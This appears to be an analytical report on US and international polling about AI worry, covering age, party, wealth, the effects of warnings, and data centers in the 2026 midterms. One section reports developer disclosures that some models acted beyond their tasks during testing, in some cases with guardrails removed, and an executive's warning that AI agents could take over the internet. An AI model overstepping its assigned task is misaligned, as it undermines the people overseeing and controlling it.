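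There isn't enough evidence to say how much existential worry has grown among the public as a whole. Pollsters have mostly worded the question differently each time, which makes a trend much harder to establish than for general concern. The 12 percent from 2018 and the 27 percent of voters who told The Argument in June 2026 that extinction was likely don't show that existential worry has doubled. The 2018 question asked people to pick the single outcome they expected from a hypothetical technology, so someone who saw a serious chance of extinction could still have picked a better outcome. YouGov has reported that liberals are becoming more likely to worry about AI ending humanity, which would fit with the change in Democrats' general concern.

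### Young adults caught up

Pew's national figure has been flat since 2023 partly because changes in different age groups cancelled out. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share in each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
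| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2023 every age group became more worried about AI. Since then, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park write about the rise, but the fall is almost as large. The older group used to be far more worried than the younger group and is now less worried.

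Each age group is a small part of the sample, so a one-year change, such as the 8-point rise among the youngest since 2025, could be partly due to chance. The longer rise is more convincing because Gallup found it too. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Young people's worry began rising after 2024 in both surveys, and has since increased by 16 points in Pew's and 20 in Gallup's.

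Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so Gallup's figures also imply a rate for people aged 30 and over. If 40 percent of all adults and 30 percent of those under 30 answered "more harm" in 2023, then about 42 percent of people aged 30 and over must have done so. The same calculation gives about 30 percent for 2025 and 37 percent for 2026. The national dip between 2023 and 2025 therefore happened entirely among people aged 30 and over, while younger adults became more negative.

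(The people in an age group also change. Someone who was 27 in 2021 is now 32, and people who were in high school then have taken the vacated places. Some of the rise may therefore come from a new generation reaching adulthood with a worse opinion of AI, and not from anybody changing their mind.)

In Pew's survey, people over 65 are still slightly more concerned about AI than young adults, and in Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 39 percent of baby boomers were "very concerned", compared with 35 percent of Generation Z. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the most likely to think that AI will be bad for society and for themselves. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over.

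Of the areas of life the Annenberg survey asked about, the generations differed most on the environment, where 67 percent of the youngest group and 35 percent of the oldest expected AI to do harm. They were much closer on privacy, at 72 and 64 percent. The generations also differed widely on jobs in a Quinnipiac poll, where 81 percent of Generation Z said AI would reduce job opportunities, compared with 57 percent of the oldest generation, nearly all of whom have presumably retired. Young people used to be more hopeful about jobs than older people, but the share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI would increase the number of US jobs fell from 14 percent in 2025 to 5 percent a year later.

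### Democrats overtook Republicans

In 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI found no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for developing high-level machine intelligence, though it warned that its estimates were imprecise. When Pew began its series in 2021, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, and the gap was about the same in 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

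The gap had closed by June 2025, when 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that it closed because Democrats' concern rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025, while Republicans' concern fell by 9 points from a 2023 peak of 59 percent. By 2026 the earlier gap had reversed, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited, according to Pew figures that Roser cites.

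Over five years, concern rose by about 25 points among Democrats. Among Republicans, it rose and then fell, ending only a few points above where it began. Democrats were 7 points more concerned than Republicans in 2026, a gap that sampling error would not easily explain. Three years earlier, Republicans were more concerned by about twice that margin.

The changes by party and by age may be partly the same change, because young adults lean Democratic and people aged 50 to 64 are more Republican. Separating the two would require figures for young Republicans and older Democrats.

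The partisan gap looks much wider in surveys that measure how strongly people feel. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned. A September poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. By contrast, when Annenberg asked what AI would do to the country, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected harm.

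Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans about whether the government can regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The two parties' views of AI companies were about the same in 2024 but have since diverged (The Washington Times, 2026). Still, only around one in ten people in either party are more excited than concerned about AI, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe concern about the pace of development as bipartisan.

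### Men and women, rich and poor

The difference between men and women seems to be much older and more stable than the difference between the parties. In 2018, 47 percent of men and 35 percent of women supported developing AI. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned about it. The questions differ, so the matching 12-point gaps are a coincidence, but women were clearly more wary in both years. Park's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) reports that men and women have become equally likely to use chatbots, although men use them more often, and that women remain more skeptical of what AI will do to their lives. Men's greater familiarity with chatbots therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference now.

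Opinion about AI used to differ sharply by education and income. In the 2018 survey, 57 percent of college graduates supported developing AI, compared with 29 percent of people with a high school education or less. Well-off and educated people are still more enthusiastic, but this no longer means that they worry less. In Quinnipiac's poll, 43 percent of graduates and 31 percent of other adults were excited about AI, while 86 percent of graduates and 77 percent of the others were concerned. Excitement was also more common in households earning over $200,000 than in those earning under $50,000 (52 versus 29 percent), but concern was almost the same (76 versus 79 percent).

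### Do richer countries worry more?

Americans are more worried about AI than most other people. Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, and concern was lower in many of the other 24 than in the US (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). Tech Brew reports that 34 percent of people internationally were more concerned than excited and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, compared with 50 and 38 percent in the US that June. A common interpretation is that people in rich countries worry more because they have more to lose from AI, or less to gain.

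The Munich Security Index is useful for testing this because it asks the same questions each year in seven rich countries and four poorer ones. The Munich Security Conference, which hosts an annual meeting on international security, produces it with the consultancy Kekst CNC. About 1,000 people in each country answer five questions about each risk: how great it is, whether it is growing, how severe the damage would be, how imminent it is, and how prepared their country is. The index combines the answers into a score from 0 to 100. *AI Alarm Bells* (Wyld, 2025) collects the scores for AI from the 2022 to 2025 editions, each based on interviews from late in the previous year.

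| Country | Late 2021 | Late 2022 | Late 2023 | Late 2024 | Change, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 44 | 45 | 55 | 59 | +15 |
| Canada | 39 | 42 | 55 | 55 | +16 |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 38 | 53 | 54 | +19 |
| Japan | 48 | 48 | 51 | 53 | +5 |
| France | 40 | 42 | 49 | 52 | +12 |
| United States | 41 | 41 | 52 | 52 | +11 |
| Italy | 39 | 40 | 49 | 52 | +13 |
| Brazil | 49 | 46 | 57 | 55 | +6 |
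| South Africa | 49 | 47 | 55 | 53 | +4 |
| India | 55 | 43 | 42 | 43 | −12 |
| China | 27 | 39 | 34 | 34 | +7 |

The average for the seven rich countries rose from 42 to 52 between late 2022 and late 2023, a period that overlaps with the jump in concern in Pew's American surveys. The increase was largest in the UK, at 15 points, and smallest in Japan, at 3. Brazil and South Africa also saw large increases over that period, so the 2023 jump wasn't limited to the US or even to rich countries, although India and China had no such jump.

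The latest scores give only weak support to the claim about wealth. The seven rich countries average 54 and the four poorer ones 46, but Brazil and South Africa also average 54, so the entire difference comes from India and China. China is much richer per person than India, yet people there worry less. Among the rich countries, the US has the highest income per person but ties with France and Italy for the lowest score.

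The claim that wealth makes people worry about AI fits the oldest data even less well. In late 2021, Indians were more worried than people in any of the other ten countries, and Brazilians and South Africans were more worried than people in all seven rich ones. China was the only poorer country where worry was low. If wealth does make people worry, it is hard to explain why this effect only began after 2022.

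These scores are an imperfect measure of worry because they also include how prepared people think their country is. A score can fall because people trust their government more, even if they think AI is just as dangerous. India's score also fell 12 points in one year, before many people there could have used ChatGPT, and a drop that large raises doubts about how comparable the samples were.

The claim also fits East Asia poorly. The region includes some of the world's richest economies, but Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed surveys from around the world and concluded that people there trust AI more than people elsewhere. Japan complicates this, because its score has been at or near the level of the Western countries since late 2023 and was above all of theirs before that. The index covers only eleven countries, too few to show what explains the differences,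 but national income alone explains little.

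## What makes people more or less worried about AI?

Since 2023, worry about AI has grown among young adults and Democrats in the US and fallen among Republicans and people aged 50 to 64. Possible causes include expected job losses, stories about chatbots harming children, people's own use of AI, what their party's politicians say, news coverage, warnings from people who work at AI companies, and incidents involving AI models. Researchers have tested a few of these in experiments. The evidence on the others is mostly about who worries and when, and nearly all of it comes from the US.

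### Jobs, children and chatbots

Expected job losses could explain why young adults have become more negative about AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62 percent in 2025 to 75 percent in 2026, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points. But the share expecting job losses also rose by 9 points among Americans aged 45 to 59, while in Pew's figures, general concern about AI fell slightly among people aged 50 to 64. The age groups don't match exactly and the fall could be chance, but expecting job losses apparently isn't enough to make people more worried about AI overall.

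Most people also seem to expect the losses to fall on others. In late 2024, 72 percent of 1,110 American adults weren't concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that by June 2026, half of Americans feared that they or someone in their household could eventually lose a job to AI. Concern may be growing, but these two figures don't measure a trend because the second question also covers other household members' jobs.

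People also worry about AI for reasons other than jobs. In an earlier Pew study cited in TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 61 percent of young adults said AI could harm people's ability to think creatively. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about job loss.

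The best evidence that harm to children makes people more worried about AI comes from Google searches. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through three years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile and follow the news. The rise shows that the stories got people's attention, but some of those people may already have been worried. In a five-country survey two months before those reports, 52 percent of parents worried about their children forming a friendship with an AI, and 69 percent about a romantic relationship.

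Two surveys found more concern about extinction among people who were more familiar with AI. In an older YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent overall.

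Using a chatbot may have alarmed these people, or people who follow AI news may be more likely both to try the products and to read about extinction. Working in technology seems to make little difference. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the industry said they were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41 percent of all adults.

Familiarity with AI doesn't explain views about jobs very well either. CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggested that this might be because they were more familiar with it. But a Quinnipiac University poll in March found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs. It also found that Americans as a whole were using AI more while liking it less, so something else has outweighed any reassurance they get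 from using it.

### Do people follow their party?

When voters know little about a subject, they often rely on party cues, which are signals from politicians about what their supporters should think. Such cues could therefore matter a lot for AI. The trend in fear of extinction looks like what cues would produce. According to YouGov, the share of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups saw the same advances in AI and many of the same headlines, so if those alone had caused the rise, conservatives should have become more worried too.

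But liberals had reasons to worry about AI without politicians telling them to. Many distrust large companies or the current administration, and may associate AI with both. They also use AI less often. In another survey by YouGov, 18 percent of very liberal Americans used it regularly, compared with 28 percent of very conservative Americans. Using AI less could be a cause of their worry or a result of it.

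Party can't explain most of the differences between individuals in any case. If two groups are the same size and a share $p_1$ of one and $p_2$ of the other is worried, then group membership accounts for this fraction of the variation in answers:

$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares. Pew's 2026 figures of 56 percent for Democrats and 49 percent for Republicans give about half of 1 percent. YouGov's 53 and 29 percent for people who call AI's risks very serious give about 6 percent. Clearer Thinking, an organization that makes tools for better reasoning, tried to predict people's concern from a whole set of demographic traits, and these explained only 8 percent of the variation. Politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Being a woman and being spiritual each predicted slightly more.

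President Trump gave the opposite cue in September 2026 when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the next day. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of how Trump was handling the presidency, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure. Seventy-three percent of Republicans said their priority for AI was safety, and 18 percent said innovation.

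Most of Trump's own voters therefore had at least some concern. The remark may still have had an effect, because the poll has no earlier figure for comparison and the news had only a day or two to spread. A Republican could also agree that extinction is a hoax and still want safe products, as someone might want seat belts without expecting to die in a crash.

### Two months of disclosures and warnings

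Trump was responding to an unusual series of disclosures and warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had acted beyond their tasks during testing, and Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. In September, two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that the industry was paying too little attention to existential threats (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). One of them, Jacob Coxon, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at 10 percent.

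On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Trump made the "hoax" remark on September 14.

If incidents and warnings make people more worried, polls from before and after this period should differ. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. The share expecting more good stayed at 34 percent. If each poll had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, the margin for the change would be about 5. Pessimism could then have risen by up to 3 points or fallen by up to 7, which rules out a jump like the one in 2023.

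In polls by the news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos, the share of respondents saying that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in the poll that ended on September 20. That was the highest since the question began in March, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). However, the rise could be due to chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so if August's was similar, the change has a margin of about 4 points. The August poll also took place after the July disclosures, so comparing the two polls can't show the disclosures' effect.

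YouGov interviewed Americans on September 18–21 and reported that concern about AI was "rising quickly". *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, a YouGov report that followed the same week of warnings, found that worry was also growing in the UK. American party politics can't be the main reason for the increase there.

YouGov and Quinnipiac may disagree partly because Quinnipiac asked about daily life. An accountant alarmed by Amodei's warning might still say that AI does her more good than harm because it helps her with spreadsheets. A question about human survival, asked in the same words in March and September, would have been a better test of the warnings' effect.

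Two other polls from September and October are less useful for measuring change. One, by CBS News, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. There is no earlier answer to the same question, so it is unclear whether fewer people wanted this in June.

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes loss of control as a more pressing concern than it used to be. But most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the developers disclosed anything. Fox News found 59 percent saying "too quickly" in January, and 71 percent said "too fast" in a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority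 of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Because the three figures come from different pollsters, the differences between them are weak evidence that worry rose or fell after the summer.

### What the September polls can't prove

Even if the change had been large and certain, its cause would have been unclear, because the resignations, Amodei's warning and Trump's remark all happened within about a week, during a midterm campaign that already included arguments over data centers. No comparable group of Americans missed all of this. Sixty-nine percent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development, but comparing them with the other 31 percent wouldn't isolate the effect of that news, because people who follow it were probably more worried to begin with.

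The small changes don't prove that the events had little effect either. Democrats may have become more worried after hearing Amodei while Republicans became less worried after hearing Trump, leaving the national figure about the same. The warnings could also have made worried people more worried, which a question with only two answers wouldn't show. Some of the effect could also have come later, or come and gone between polls.

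To separate the causes, a pollster would have had to interview a few hundred people every day from July onward, or reinterview the same people after each event. The timing could then rule out some causes, since a rise in worry on September 13 couldn't be due to a remark on September 14. An experiment can separate the causes better, because the researcher decides who hears a warning.

In the September polls, most adults already thought AI was moving too fast, and about half expected it to do more harm than good. These people may have heard the warnings as confirmation of what they believed. In 2023, many Americans were thinking about AI for the first time, so an alarming headline could change more minds.

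### Did the models go "rogue"?

Many journalists described the July disclosures as AI "going rogue", and Quinnipiac's release mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Veiga's article for the Associated Press defines "going rogue" as an AI acting beyond the task it was given. The term is accurate by that definition, since the developers said this had happened.

But most readers don't look up the definition of "rogue." A rogue police officer knows the rules and breaks them for his own reasons, so the word suggests a machine with intentions that has turned against its owner. Some observers also pointed out that people had disabled some of the models' guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. On this view, the disclosures were mainly about human decisions.

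The objection is older than these incidents. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with the autonomy of the humans who build and use them. Johnson and Verdicchio wanted "AI system" to include both the software and the people around it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly argues that when organizations describe AI in humanlike terms, they can overstate its independence and obscure who made which decision.

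The critics are right that "rogue" leaves out the people who removed the safeguards. Those people are to blame, but the incidents still matter because they show something about how the models behave. Developers test models with fewer safeguards partly to learn what the models would do if the safeguards failed, and someone outside the company might remove them too.

Word choice could affect whom people blame as well as how much they worry. "The model went rogue" directs attention to the machine, while "the company switched off the guardrails" directs it to the managers. Both could be frightening. A pollster could test this cheaply by describing the same incident to everyone but using the word "rogue" for only a random half. Without such a test, the claim that the word "rogue" itself has frightened people is plausible but unproven. The review of anthropomorphism suggests that humanlike language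 makes speculative dangers more vivid, but says that the language's causal role needs more research.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also complain that extinction warnings make people overlook the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and that the Washington Post published a similar piece a week later. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems.

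The argument that warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms assumes that attention is scarce. If it is, reading a story about extinction should make people less worried about problems such as biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

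Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

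The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would appear significant by chance.

| Rating | Scale | Feb. 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
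| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading five headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect is small, but so was the amount of reading. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are positive, when they should be negative if the distraction argument is right about individuals. One of the five is significant, so a frightening story about AI may even make its other dangers seem slightly worse.

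The exception is the −0.42 in May, which fell just short of significance after the correction (adjusted p = 0.051). Someone who already believed that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms might reasonably take it seriously. But the effect didn't reappear a month later in a larger sample, and it conflicts with another result from the May experiment, in which the extinction headlines seemed to make people think immediate harm was more likely.

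Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks isn't "automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. That qualification is justified, because participants gave their ratings right after reading and could rate every risk highly. Distraction could still happen over months if editors with a fixed number of pages print extinction stories in place of others.

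Survey respondents can rate every risk as serious, but newspapers and legislatures have limited time, so talk of extinction may still distract them from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each step of the argument that it does. For example, critics say that extinction talk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk, and even if the talk did attract money, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from addressing bias or misinformation. These objections put the burden of proof on the critics, but they are not evidence that institutions haven't been distracted.

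### Which warnings do people find compelling?

Campaigners ask which danger makes people want to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives. Because people had to choose, they couldn't call every message very compelling, as they could on a rating scale.

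Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children were also near the top, and those about existential risk came last. Children was the most consistent theme, with all three of its messages doing well. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and two coauthors work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and the fourth works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They were looking for ways to mobilize the public, and had argued on psychological grounds that extinction messages would fail. Their aims and expectations don't make the data wrong, and people who fear extinction have some reason to hope for the opposite result. But the authors also wrote the messages, and with only three per theme, a single message can change a theme's score a lot. For example, the mental health theme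 scored low largely because of one message, about an AI therapist who made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to about zero.

The method also only ranks the six themes, so extinction could come last whether all of them motivate people or none do. The survey asked people what would move them to act but didn't record whether anyone signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, since many felt it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message might therefore produce fewer calls to legislators than its score suggests.

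Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor result for extinction partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to their lack of any personal experience to connect it to. They admit that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced public attitudes even though it showed the aftermath of a nuclear war. They reply that the danger seemed real to viewers because they had learned about Hiroshima at school and many remembered the Second World War.

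If that is right, the message test may be out of date. It took place nine months before developers disclosed that their own models had acted beyond their tasks, and eleven months before a chief executive warned about the near future. These events gave people something real to connect an extinction message to. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether existential risk still ranks last.

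### Films, stories and a book talk

Studies of films on other subjects suggest that fiction and documentaries can change attitudes. Besides *The Day After*, Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on *An Inconvenient Truth*, about climate change, and on whether viewers of *Cowspiracy* intended to eat less meat. For AI, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the 1984 film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". His first fear seems to come from his work and the second from the film.

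One experiment did test stories about AI, though it measured which harms people could think of and not how worried they were. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared people who read stories about AI in medicine, people who read and discussed them, and a control group. The researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers were spread using Shannon entropy,

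$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that fall into type $i$. The result was 2.3 in the control group, 2.9 among readers and 3.7 among people who also discussed the stories. Since $2^H$ is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy, this is like going from 5 kinds of harm to 8 and then to 13. The control group mostly named worse health, loss of services and breaches of privacy. Political and cultural harms came up only in the discussion group.

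Stories can make people worry about a wider range of things, at least briefly, and discussion seems to add more worries than reading does. This might be because discussion takes longer, or because participants pick up ideas from each other.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of a book talk. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and cowrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At Harvard in March 2026, he spoke for 13 minutes about the book's argument, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment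 of humanity if companies continued largely unimpeded.

The rise in the median estimate from 50 to 70 percent overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it, and 6 lowered it.

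People who attend a talk about a book with that title also aren't typical. Their median answer before the talk was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two researchers.

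People who had heard less about the subject before tended to raise their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

All the groups arrived with similar estimates, but afterward the newcomers, who knew least, tended to give the highest ones. So they don't seem to have been just catching up with people who already knew the arguments. Perhaps the better-informed people also knew the counterarguments, or had made up their minds long ago. Kestin and Soares didn't survey the audience again later, so the newcomers may have returned to their old estimates within a week.

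## Does worry about AI change how people vote?

In June 2026, 27 percent of American voters told The Argument that AI was likely to make humanity go extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The Argument reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and included it. Roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction therefore treated AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of other voters. Because of rounding, the 7 percent could be anything from 4 to 11, but even at 11, about nine in ten voters who expected extinction left AI out of their top two.

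Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* didn't show how badly the issue would hurt Republicans in 2022. If he is right, AI's low importance to voters today is a poor guide to how important it would be after a disaster.

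### A low priority, but rising

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by Blue Rose Research, a firm that does research for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance in January 2026. But AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue on the list.

By the autumn, pollsters were asking about data centers more than about AI in general. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the country's most important issue. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a late October survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot.ai, in which 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, placing them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had reason to welcome a low number, but the NBC poll found the same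 percentage.

These figures don't show that salience fell after June, because The Argument asked about AI as a whole and let people name two issues. The figures may also be too low. As Reason points out, voters disliked data centers mostly because of electricity prices, so someone angry about their bill could have answered "cost of living".

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, were the first large test of whether worry about AI changes votes, and voters' answers suggested that AI mattered to many of them. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers had played a major or crucial part in their choice of a candidate for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), about a quarter called AI data centers "crucial."

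An experiment in the TrueDot survey helps to explain the difference. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Just 33 percent of that half reported any influence. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points, so the wording must have caused most of this 24-point gap. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because asking people how much something mattered encourages them to say that it did.

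People also cited many issues at once. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent cited government corruption, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. In Wlezien's model, the weights a voter puts on different issues add up to 1, so someone who calls these four issues and AI and data centers major factors can't have given each a large weight. The 56 percent for AI and data centers is therefore compatible with a small average effect.

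### What candidates talked about

Candidates behaved as though the subject mattered. More than 700 had run digital ads about data centers by late September, according to an analysis cited in Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026). The $173 million total in Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026) includes both sides' advertising. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

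Few of these ads seem to have been about AI escaping human control. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found in *The AI Election* (2026) that Democratic messages in 136 races for Congress or governor talked about holding the industry to account. It had found only two ads mentioning "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. The messages most often linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or political corruption. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, and others talked about protecting children or about insurers using AI to deny health care.

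Tech Oversight argues that the message must work because campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them. That is some evidence, but campaigns also copy each other, and just before the election operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that campaign attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters. If the testing was good, it suggests that messages about bills and billionaires work better than messages about extinction.

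President Trump took the opposite side, writing in August that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

### Two networks of super PACs

A *super PAC* is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two super PAC networks focus on AI. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million.

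The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money went toward elections.

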